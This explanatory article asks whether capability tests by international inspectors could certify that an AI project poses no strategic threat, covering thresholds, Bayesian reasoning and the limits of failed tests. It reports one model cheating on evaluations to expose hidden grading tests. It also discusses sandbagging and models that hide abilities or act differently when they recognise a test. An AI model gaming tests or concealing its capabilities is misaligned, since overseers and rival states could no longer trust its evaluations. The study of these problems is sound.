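# Capability Evaluations by International Inspectors as Evidence That an AI Model Is Not a Threat

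## The certificate and the argument behind it

A *capability evaluation* tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do when it tries, rather than what it tends to do in ordinary use. AI companies run these tests on their own models, and some national institutes and independent evaluators run them too. Under some proposals for preventing a dangerous AI race between states, inspectors acting for other states or an international body would test the models of a state or company (the *host*). If the models fell below an agreed level of danger, the inspectors would issue a *certificate* to that effect, and rival states would leave the host's project alone.

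No such international inspectorate exists as of December 2026. The evidence on whether one could work comes from the evaluators who already test models and from the history of arms control.

### Models, weights and tests

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called *weights*. To train a language model, a developer has it predict each next fragment of an enormous quantity of text and code, and after every batch shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Further rounds of training, called *post-training*, make the model follow instructions and carry out tasks. The finished model is a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, copy it or train it further.

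Researchers can trace some of what happens inside a model, but nobody can yet tell from its weights whether it could, say, hack into a bank. So inspectors have to give it tasks and count its successes.

In a capture-the-flag hacking test, for example, the inspectors build a small computer network with no connection to the internet. They leave a flaw on one machine, such as an old web server with a known hole in it. On a second machine, which an intruder can reach only through the first, they hide a random string of characters called the flag. They tell the model what to look for and connect it to a command line through software called a *scaffold*, which passes the model's commands to the network and returns the output. The model can scan, write code, fail and try again until it submits the string or reaches its step limit. Grading only requires checking whether the string matches. Because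 a model's output varies from run to run, the inspectors repeat each task, perhaps ten times. They also include tasks that range from a few minutes' work for a trained person to several days'. A certificate might rest on a rule such as "the model never solved any of the ten hardest tasks".

Choices in the test set-up affect the score. If the developer has trained the model to refuse hacking requests, the model may decline the task, and the inspectors will have measured the refusal training instead of the skill, so they need a version without that training. A model that fails a task may also succeed at it with a better scaffold or a larger budget, without any change to its weights. A success is much easier to interpret, because it shows that the model can do the task, provided the answer had not leaked into the training data.

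### Why a rival might act against a project

The demand for certificates comes from an argument about deterrence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would endanger its rivals whether or not it kept control of the system. Losing control would expose everyone to the consequences, while keeping it would let the state speed up all its later military research.

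Hendrycks and colleagues describe two degrees of advantage that might follow. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries while leaving their nuclear deterrent intact, for example by suddenly destroying a country's critical infrastructure with a cyberweapon. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would also cancel the deterrent, perhaps by locating every submarine and mobile launcher, or by building a missile defence good enough to stop retaliation.

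They argue that a rival that sees this coming would sabotage the project rather than wait. Its options escalate from covertly degrading a training run to cyberattacks to physical strikes on datacentres. Because each power can do this to the other, neither dares make an open bid for dominance. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the nuclear age, and claim that it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. To show that leaders think this way about a rising rival, they point to Bertrand Russell, who proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and to American deliberations in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme. These cases are mixed evidence, since neither attack happened.

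Sabotage may also not work so reliably. Large developers spread their computing over many sites, and a cyberattack might delay a project by only days or weeks. But a state can consider an attack without being sure it would succeed, and it then needs to know which projects to worry about.

The analogy with MAD fails on that point. Under MAD, the trigger for retaliation is a missile launch, which satellites and radar can detect, whereas under MAIM it is a judgement about what a project is going to produce. From the outside, a datacentre full of chips that serve office software looks much like one where a developer is training a system that could upset the balance of power. The *destabilizing threshold*, the level of capability at which a rival would feel threatened enough to act, has no visible marker.

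A state also cannot solve the problem by threatening every project. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to adopt AI widely in their economies and armed forces, and a threat against all of it would threaten ordinary commerce. It would also deter nobody, because a host that expects an attack whether or not it holds back has no reason to hold back.

The same paper concedes that sorting the projects is the harder part of the scheme. It separates "tame" technical problems, which have clear boundaries and criteria of success, from "wicked" ones, which are open-ended and create new difficulties with each attempted solution. It classes preparing cyberattacks on datacentres as tame, and defining escalation thresholds, watching rival projects and adapting verification as AI evolves as wicked. It also recommends transparency into datacentres to help keep the regime stable, and testing by inspectors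 is one way to provide some.

### What the inspectors have to achieve

A certificate is useful only if it changes what a suspicious rival does, and a little arithmetic shows how much that requires. Let $p$ be the probability that the rival assigns, before any inspection, to the project being dangerous. Let $f$ be the chance that a dangerous project gets a certificate anyway (a false clearance), and $g$ the chance that a harmless project fails to get one (a false alarm). By Bayes' rule, the rival who sees a certificate should now put the danger at

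$$p' = \frac{pf}{pf + (1-p)(1-g)}$$

Suppose the rival initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the project is dangerous, and the inspectors clear 5 percent of dangerous projects and wrongly refuse 10 percent of harmless ones. A certificate lowers the rival's estimate to about 2.3 percent. If the inspectors instead clear half of all dangerous projects, the estimate falls only to 19 percent. If dangerous projects pass as often as harmless ones, it stays at 30 percent.

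The rival's estimate of $f$ is the one that matters. Even if the inspectors are confident in their methods, a rival that suspects the host can fool them, or that they take the host's word for things, will assume a high $f$ and discount the certificate. The rival is much harder to convince than a regulator who can subpoena the company.

The higher the stakes, the lower the estimate has to be. In the simplest model the rival tolerates the project when $p'L < C$, where $L$ is what it would lose if a dangerous project went ahead and $C$ is what it would lose by sabotaging the project, including through retaliation. If $L$ is fifty times $C$, the rival tolerates the project only when $p'$ is below 2 percent. The inspectors in the example, who catch 95 dangerous projects in 100, would fall just short; they would have to catch about 96. The numbers are invented, and real leaders do not calculate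 this way, but the model shows how much harder the inspectors' job becomes when one side thinks its survival is at stake.

False alarms do damage too. With the same figures, one harmless project in ten would fail to get its certificate. The rival would then think there was about an 80 percent chance that the project was dangerous. Hosts who foresee this will be reluctant to let inspectors in at all. Lowering the threshold makes false clearances rarer but false alarms more common, so inspectors need better tests to reduce both.

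The certificate also has to come in time. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that a state may be tempted to act while a rival's project is still vulnerable. If an inspection takes months to set up and report, that state may already have made its decision, and the host may have trained another model.

### The argument in five premises

Between "the model failed the tests" and "the project is no threat" lie several steps. Written out, the argument runs:

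1. States and inspectors can express the danger as a threshold that tests can measure.
2. A model that fails the tests lacks the capability.
3. The model will stay below the threshold for as long as the certificate lasts.
4. The model that the inspectors tested is the one the host declared, and the project has no stronger one.
5. A project whose strongest model is below the threshold is no threat.

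If all five hold, rivals can tolerate the project.

The superweapons listed above show the problem with a measurable threshold. A state might use AI to locate submarines or stop missiles after years of work, but an inspector cannot set these as test tasks. The tests therefore have to measure something earlier and more general, such as skill at hacking or at AI research itself, and states have to agree that this is the right proxy. Hendrycks and colleagues add that some superweapons remain "unknown unknowns", and nobody can write a test for those.

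Most of the technical dispute is over whether failing a test shows that a model lacks the ability it tests for. The model in the hacking test may have failed because it cannot hack, because the inspectors gave it poor tools, or because the developer, or conceivably the model itself, arranged for it to underperform.

Even a correct result describes the model only on the day of the test, with the scaffold the inspectors used. The host can then write better software around the same weights or train them further, so the model may soon be more capable than it was when certified.

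The premise about identity, that the inspectors tested the right model, raises the usual arms control worries. A host with something to hide would show the inspectors a weaker model or keep a second one elsewhere. There are proposals for tying a test to a declared set of weights, but finding an undeclared model probably requires different tools.

The last premise is easy to overlook because people say "the AI" when they mean the whole enterprise. A *project* consists of staff, chips, code, data and methods as well as models, and its present models may be weak evidence of what it will build next. Scale also matters. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves write that power will depend on both how capable AI systems are and how many chips there are to run them, and a test of one copy of one model measures only capability. Proposals to inspect whole laboratories are meant to address these limits.

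The argument needs all five premises, so modest doubts about each add up. If a rival is 90 percent sure of each premise and treats them as independent, it should be about 59 percent sure that all five hold ($0.9^5$). If they are not independent, the figure could lie anywhere between 50 and 90 percent. The certificate therefore gives the rival less reassurance than any single premise would suggest. In the independent case, the remaining 41 percent is the chance that at least one premise is false, and the project may be harmless even then.

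### What the Shenzhen talks produced

The closest thing to a negotiation on any of this is a dialogue between the United States and China. The two governments held the first round in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to continue the dialogue, with the next meeting by November, and to open a channel for serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify.

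On 10 November, ahead of a Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying that the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would fall far short of inspection. Each state would learn something about how the other tests its own models, but neither would test the other's, and nobody would certify anything. It could still matter, because states that measure capability differently can hardly agree on a threshold.

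The summit publicly produced less than Bessent had said it would. When the leaders met on 19 November, China promised more cooperation on AI in its readout, which contained no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent then told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. His remarks, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, do not mention an exchange of testing methods. On the same day Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reports that he did not describe their content, their timing or how the two countries would apply them.

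The understanding on military AI is also thin. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included it ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). China's foreign ministry spoke of keeping AI under human control but named no limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* observes. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* also notes. A capability evaluation could not check the understanding, because it is a promise about how armed forces will use AI, and a model's skill does not show who gives the orders.

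The dialogue is separate from the summits, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next round would be on 27 November. Expectations for it are modest. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Outside checks are advancing faster within one country than between countries. Six American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These auditors may be useful to the American government, but a rival state has little reason to trust them. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes the G20 countries will agree to a "pact" on common AI standards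 at their Manchester summit in November 2027. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays reporting by Politico, says that few people know what form the pact would take and that Burnham would need approval from both Washington and Beijing.

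## The destabilizing threshold

A shared standard for testing models would reassure rivals only if they agreed on what the tests should measure. The first premise of the argument for certificates is that rivals can agree on a capability to use as a proxy for the danger and on the level at which it becomes intolerable.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", but they do not say how large. AI developers have been more specific, because they use thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the safety policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine of them. The most common thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

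### What inspectors could measure

Those three capabilities are the obvious candidates for an international threshold. A fourth candidate is a general measure of the length of the tasks a model can complete.

| Capability | What a test can observe | What a rival would take it to indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Success on research and engineering tasks | A lead that will soon grow too fast to close |
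| Cyberattack | Working attacks on well-defended software | Power to disable infrastructure or military networks |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Correct advice, and what novices achieve with it | Mass-casualty attacks, by terrorists or a state |
| General time horizon | The longest tasks the model completes half the time | Ability to replace skilled staff in many fields at once |

Automated AI research comes closest to what worries a rival under MAIM. A project whose models do the work of its researchers could build better models, use those to develop the next generation, and pull away within months. But automated research is hard to define in a way that inspectors could test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of concern for self-improvement, High and Critical. A model is High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer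 as an assistant, compared with 2024. It is Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. Inspectors can give a model research tasks, but to judge the High level or the fivefold speed-up they would need the company's own records of how fast it has been working.

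*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI has not defined a "generational" improvement or said how many months "several" means. For GPT-5.5, self-improvement was also the only category that OpenAI tracked without any external evaluator. The paper argues that the threshold triggers too late as well. Six months at five times the 2024 pace would amount to two and a half years of progress, and the paper puts the total at about three. By then, a rival that had waited for the signal might have lost its chance to act. The paper notes that Anthropic used a factor of two instead of five.

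Inspectors can test hacking more directly, because a model in a test attacks the same kinds of software as a real intruder would. OpenAI treats a model as High in cybersecurity if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. It treats a model as Critical if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

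OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in about seven months. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out Critical for an unreleased model called Astra, and on 1 September it confirmed the finding in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days. Experts then had it target a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer.

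This is good evidence of hacking skill but weaker evidence of strategic danger. An attacker who wants to cripple a country also has to get into many separate control systems, stay hidden in them and strike at the same time. OpenAI later released Astra because it judged the safeguards sufficient, though it at first restricted the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group. If rivals had adopted OpenAI's Critical level as their destabilizing threshold, a commercial product would have crossed it. OpenAI can accept a dangerous capability because it controls the safeguards, but they do little to reassure a rival state, since the host could switch them off.

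Developers distinguish between helping amateurs and helping experts with biological and chemical weapons. An earlier Anthropic policy, which METR quotes, had one threshold for significantly helping people with basic technical training make and use such weapons, and a higher one for substantially helping moderately resourced state programmes. Anthropic now uses thresholds called CB-1 and CB-2, and treats its model Claude Opus 5.5 as past the first but not the second.

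The tests mostly measure advice. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by CSIS, cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work. The trial is old for this field, so its result may not hold for current models, but it does show that success on a written test can coexist with failure in the laboratory.

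A threshold based on what amateurs could do with a model also concerns the wrong actor for this purpose, because a state that wants a biological weapon can hire experts. Hendrycks and colleagues treat bioweapons mainly as a problem of keeping AI from terrorists, which all the great powers have an interest in doing. Rivals might therefore find a biological threshold the easiest to agree on, even though they would learn the least from it about whether a project could upset the balance of power.

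### Whether the tests reach far enough

A general measure would spare states from guessing which skill will matter. The best known is METR's *50 percent time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR records or estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve for its chance of success on a task that takes a person $t$ hours:

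$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

Here $k$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the horizon, the task length at which $P(h)$ is one half. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk, incremental improvement. That is close to the kind of finding a certificate would need, and METR could make it because the model still failed many of the longer tasks.

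When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the data no longer show the task length at which its success rate falls to one half, so the estimate depends on a few results. METR says estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Cheating can also make a capability estimate unreliable. METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests that would grade it, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 40). Excluding them gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400, with the upper end equal to more than five years of full-time work), and counting them as successes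 gave more than 270 hours. METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds when you are barefoot and more than 3,000 when you put on boots.

Either way of scoring is defensible. A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the task, but it has shown a skill at breaking into systems, which a rival might find more alarming. States that set a limit in hours would have to agree on the scoring rule beforehand, because a host would argue for 11 hours and its rival for 270.

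The critic of OpenAI's self-improvement threshold proposes replacing it with a halt when the time horizon, as measured by an independent body, reaches two months. Two months of full-time work is about 330 hours, roughly twenty times the time horizon above which METR considers its measurements unreliable. Sol may already have been close to the two-month limit under one scoring rule, but was at about a thirtieth of it under another. METR could write longer tasks, but timing three people on each of twenty two-month tasks would take about ten person-years. By the time the tasks were ready, a model might have seen them or become too capable for them to measure.

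METR still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That inference is reasonable when the company is cooperative. An inspector acting for a rival state could not rely on it as much, because the host would supply the scores and the trend would not reveal a secret breakthrough.

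OpenAI has suggested a measure that does not run out of difficult tasks. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare models by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text or code that it has not seen before. The logarithm of perplexity is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. Lower is better. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the scores as about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began solving open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.5 equally likely fragments, and the later model among 2.1.

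In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, proposed basing shared thresholds on perplexity alongside other evaluations. But nobody knows beforehand which score is dangerous. Pachocki expects new capabilities to emerge between scores of 0.68 and 0.70, but OpenAI does not know what they will be.

The measure also leaves out post-training. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they were released almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came after the first large training run, so a limit on perplexity would have missed it. Developers also divide text into fragments differently and train on different data, which makes their scores hard to compare. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures because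 they come from tests on its internal code, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes. Inspectors could avoid relying on developers' figures by scoring every model on their own text, if hosts let them see the probabilities the models assign.

### One model, two owners

Even with a perfect test, inspectors would have to decide what to compare the score with. An *absolute threshold* is a fixed level of capability that counts as dangerous whoever reaches it. A *relative threshold* is a lead over rival projects that is large enough to count as dangerous.

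Suppose inspectors test the same model, with the same weights and surrounding software, in two situations. In the first, it belongs to a state whose nearest rival is three years behind, has nothing comparable to defend its networks with, and can expect the gap to widen. In the second, it belongs to a state that is three years behind its rival, which long ago built something better and patched the flaws this model could find. The scores are the same, but the first rival has reason to consider sabotage and the second has almost none. Inspectors therefore cannot tell from the scores alone whether the project is a threat.

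The case for deterrence involves both kinds of threshold. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies two incentives behind MAIM: the risks of advanced AI, and the possibility that an opponent will gain a decisive strategic advantage. The first calls for an absolute threshold, since a trailing state can lose control of its AI too. The second calls for a relative threshold, since it depends on who is ahead. A certificate that addresses only one of these incentives leaves the other in place.

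Developers' capability thresholds are mostly absolute. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection, provided that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and that its safeguards stay stricter than the other developer's. The capability threshold stays the same in that case. Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable AI becomes "relative to people", but a state can be far ahead of its rival while both remain under such a limit.

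To apply a relative threshold, inspectors would have to test the best models on both sides. Each state would then learn something about its own standing that it might prefer to hide, and a certificate could lapse because the rival's latest project had failed, even if the host's model had not changed. The measurement errors would also matter more, because they affect the estimate of the gap. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, put the doubling time for software capabilities at seven months. At that rate, the difference between the 11.3-hour and 71-hour estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol corresponds to about 19 months of progress, so the choice of scoring rule alone could make two equally capable models appear that far apart.

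One way out is a common ceiling. If every state stays below a level $T$, and the weaker state is at level $R$, no lead can exceed $T - R$. If the weaker state will tolerate a lead of up to $D$, the ceiling has to satisfy

$$T \leq R + D$$

A capability ceiling is attractive because inspectors then need only an absolute test. But the ceiling has to stay within reach of the weaker state, and can rise only as that state catches up. The leader would give up most of its advantage, and the weaker state would have a reason to understate its own capabilities to keep the ceiling low.

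The current leader seems unlikely to accept those terms. Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommend extending the US lead over China to gain time for managing risks and more leverage in negotiations. A longer lead could well provide that leverage, but it also moves American projects closer to any relative threshold that China might hold.

The threshold also depends on what a state already has besides the model. Musheno compares a harmful outcome to a gate and an actor's resources to a ladder, to which AI adds some of the missing rungs. An explanation of uranium enrichment is of little use to someone without centrifuges but could help a state with a civilian nuclear industry. In the thought experiment, the state behind in AI might still alarm its rival if the model supplied the one thing its weapons programme lacked.

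### Warning lines

Since tests are imprecise and capabilities keep growing, inspectors would want to give a warning before a model reaches the real threshold. OpenAI does this internally. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores set beforehand that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level. When a model reaches one, a group of senior staff can order a deeper study by experts. OpenAI also treats any single measurement as a lower bound, because better scaffolds may later elicit more capability from the same model.

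The size of the margin depends on how long it has to last and how wrong the test might be. Suppose the real threshold is a time horizon of $T$ hours, capability doubles every $d$ months, the next inspection is $m$ months away, and the test may understate the horizon by a factor of $u$. The warning line should then be no higher than

$$W = \frac{T}{u \times 2^{m/d}}$$

Suppose the threshold is 160 hours, about a month's work, with inspections every six months and a doubling time of seven months. If the test could be wrong by a factor of two, the warning line is about 44 hours, which is still above the range where METR trusts its measurements. If the test could be wrong by a factor of six, roughly the gap between two of the estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, the line falls to about 15 hours. METR's tasks can just about measure that, but Sol would be near the line even when METR counts all of Sol's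 cheating as failure, so inspectors could not say with confidence which side it was on.

OpenAI's warning about Astra worked as intended. On 7 August, more than three weeks before it confirmed the finding, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level and paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It had been similarly cautious about the lower level, planning as though each new model might turn out to be High. However, OpenAI still controlled the threshold, and a rival would want the rules settled before a model came close to them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI was revising its framework after Astra neared the Critical level.

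Precaution also has drawbacks. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing it needs, and the company paused some training for two weeks and held back larger runs for longer. A developer may accept these drawbacks for the sake of safety. A premature alarm between states is more dangerous, because the response might be sabotage.

A line set low enough to be safe would also catch many ordinary products. If states had set their cyber warning line at OpenAI's High level, they would have had about seven months' notice of Astra, but the line would also have flagged models that OpenAI was already selling to the public. Rivals would have had to spend those months threatening ordinary commercial services or ignoring the warnings, and if they ignored enough warnings, they would stop believing them.

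The harm depends partly on how a state responds when a model crosses the line. Fist and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI development would outweigh the harm, and they want preparations that would cost little even if automated research never becomes dangerous. If a project crossed a threshold, they would encourage the company to move resources from its riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. States could likewise agree to respond to a warning with more frequent inspections and reserve threats for the real threshold. That would let them set a lower line, though a rival would have to trust that the host was not using the extra time to finish the project.

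## A failed test as evidence of inability

The second premise of the argument for certificates is that a model lacks the capability if it stays below the states' agreed warning line in every test.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates *competence*, which is having a capability, from *performance*, which is showing it. Inspectors observe only performance. A success is close to proof of competence, because a model can hardly take over a network by accident. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, reports that Anthropic's model took over the whole of a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. The attack had 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The seven failures do not weaken the evidence that the model can carry out such an attack.

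If all ten attempts had failed, AISI would have known much less, because inability is only one of the possible explanations.

### What a run of failures rules out

Let $\pi$ be the probability that a model succeeds on any one attempt at a task. It fails $n$ independent attempts in a row with probability $(1-\pi)^n$. If $\pi$ were large, a long run of failures would be very unlikely, so inspectors can rule out values of $\pi$ that would produce such a run less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value they cannot rule out is the 95 percent upper bound:

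$$\pi_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this bound for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the side effect in question. They warn against concluding from such a trial that a treatment is harmless. The bound is 26 percent after ten failures and 1 percent after 300. The $3/n$ shortcut is accurate only when $n$ is above about 30.

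Ten failures are compatible with a model that succeeds one time in four, and the host can keep trying after the inspectors leave. If the model's true success rate is exactly at the 95 percent upper confidence bound, a host that makes as many attempts as the inspectors did, whether ten or 300, has a 95 percent chance of at least one success. The ability to retry matters less when a failed attempt sets the host back, for example by alerting the defenders, but a host searching for a flaw in a copy of the target's software can fail in private as often as it likes.

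The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, and attempts at similar tasks with the same scaffold usually are not. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction. If trials come in families of $m$, with correlation $\rho$ within each family, the inspectors should divide their count by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With families of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, 300 attempts carry about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1 percent to roughly 1.9 percent. Kaur calls this a rough approximation. She also points out that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last answer, has run only one trial.

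Even a tight bound applies only to the same model, task and set-up. In its April report, AISI said that Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which involved industrial control systems. AISI added that this did not necessarily show weakness against such systems, because the model had got stuck on the ordinary office computing that came before them. By May, AISI had tested a newer *checkpoint*, a version of the model saved later in training. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that this version solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. If AISI had recorded 300 failures in April, its 1 percent bound would have been correct for the April version but would not have applied to the May version.

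The difference between the versions also confused people outside AISI. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that some observers rated Mythos Preview no better than GPT-5.5 because they relied on benchmark results from an early checkpoint. Anthropic had given its partners a much stronger checkpoint.

### How often a capable model fails

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking of any trial that reports no side effects how thorough its methods for detecting them were, and how many patients it followed and for how long. The upper bound addresses the second question. The first is usually more important for inspectors, because a capable model can fail every attempt if they give it poor tools or if the model or its developer is hiding what it can do.

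Bayes' rule, used earlier to value a certificate, can also account for how thorough a single test is. Suppose the rival again starts at 30 percent, and a model below the threshold has a 98 percent chance of failing the test. The rival's estimate after a failed test then depends on the *miss rate*, the chance that a model above the threshold also fails.

| Miss rate | Probability of capability after a failed test | Probability of capability after a passed test |
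|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 4 percent | 95 percent |
| 50 percent | 18 percent | 91 percent |
| 90 percent | 28 percent | 68 percent |

If capable models usually fail the test, a failure barely changes the rival's initial estimate of 30 percent, though a pass still changes it a lot. A certificate's value depends mostly on the miss rate, the share of capable models that fail. Inspectors cannot determine that rate from the results of the model they are testing.

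Inspectors cannot remove this uncertainty by repeating the test. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that something common to every attempt, such as an unsuitable scaffold, would make a capable model fail each time. However many times the model fails, the rival's estimate of the chance that it is capable cannot fall below about 8 percent. The upper bound on the success rate would still keep shrinking towards zero, so a report that gave only that bound would look more and more reassuring.

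Kaur's remedy is a *positive control*, a reference model known to have the capability. Inspectors run the whole procedure on it and count how often they detect the capability. She writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the detection rate, and that without it nobody can judge how strong the evidence from a clean result is.

Inspectors would need many controls, because the zero-success bound applies to their own misses. If they test ten capable models and detect all ten, their miss rate could still be as high as 26 percent, and the rival's estimate of the chance that a model that fails the test is capable could be as high as 10 percent. To get that estimate below 2 percent, the level at which the rival in the earlier example would tolerate the project, inspectors would have to detect 63 out of 63. If the threshold is near the limit of what any AI can do,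 few models, perhaps none, will be above it to serve as controls.

Inspectors can get stronger evidence from a failed test by choosing tasks that a dangerous model would find easy. Kaur defends clean results on this ground against critics who regard safety benchmarks as nearly worthless. Her example concerns harmful answers rather than skill, but the arithmetic is the same. If a dangerous model would answer 1 in 100 prompts harmfully and an acceptable model 1 in 200, then seeing no harmful answers to 520 prompts lowers the odds that a model is dangerous about fourteenfold. If the rates were 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, the same result would lower the odds by less than 3 percent.

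"The model never solved any of the ten hardest tasks" is a poor rule for a certificate, because a dangerous model might well fail those tasks. Failures on tasks of medium difficulty would be better evidence, but a rule based on them would raise more false alarms.

A positive control also has to resemble the model under test. Kaur notes that if the model under test behaves differently when it recognises a test, the detection rate on the control will be too high. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives a mathematical argument that no test of behaviour alone can solve this problem. For example, inspectors might show a model pairs of programs in which one program has a hidden flaw. A model that cannot see the flaw has to treat the two programs alike, which inspectors who can see it will notice, but a model that does see the flaw can choose to answer the same way. The tests therefore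 give a lower bound on what the model can tell apart but no upper bound, and Mahran concludes that anyone who infers inability from failed tests alone is assuming that the model cooperates.

The proof covers idealised models that can work out exactly how a weaker model would answer. Real models may imitate weaker ones badly, and Mahran accepts that a better evaluator can sometimes catch an inexact imitation. The result is a reason to look for evidence besides test scores, but it doesn't show how often models conceal their abilities.

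### The inability argument in safety cases

Engineers in dangerous industries have long had to argue that something will not happen. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) says safety cases were formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965, and stresses that engineers maintain them from the start of development until they decommission the system.

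*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that an AI is safe by comparing them to reasons a robber might not steal a diamond. The robber might be an infant (inability), be in jail (control), be honest (trustworthiness), or have the all-clear from a trusted head of security (deference). A developer can use any of these to justify releasing a product. A certificate meant to reassure a rival state has to rest mainly on inability, because the inspected state could remove the controls or retrain the model to be less honest.

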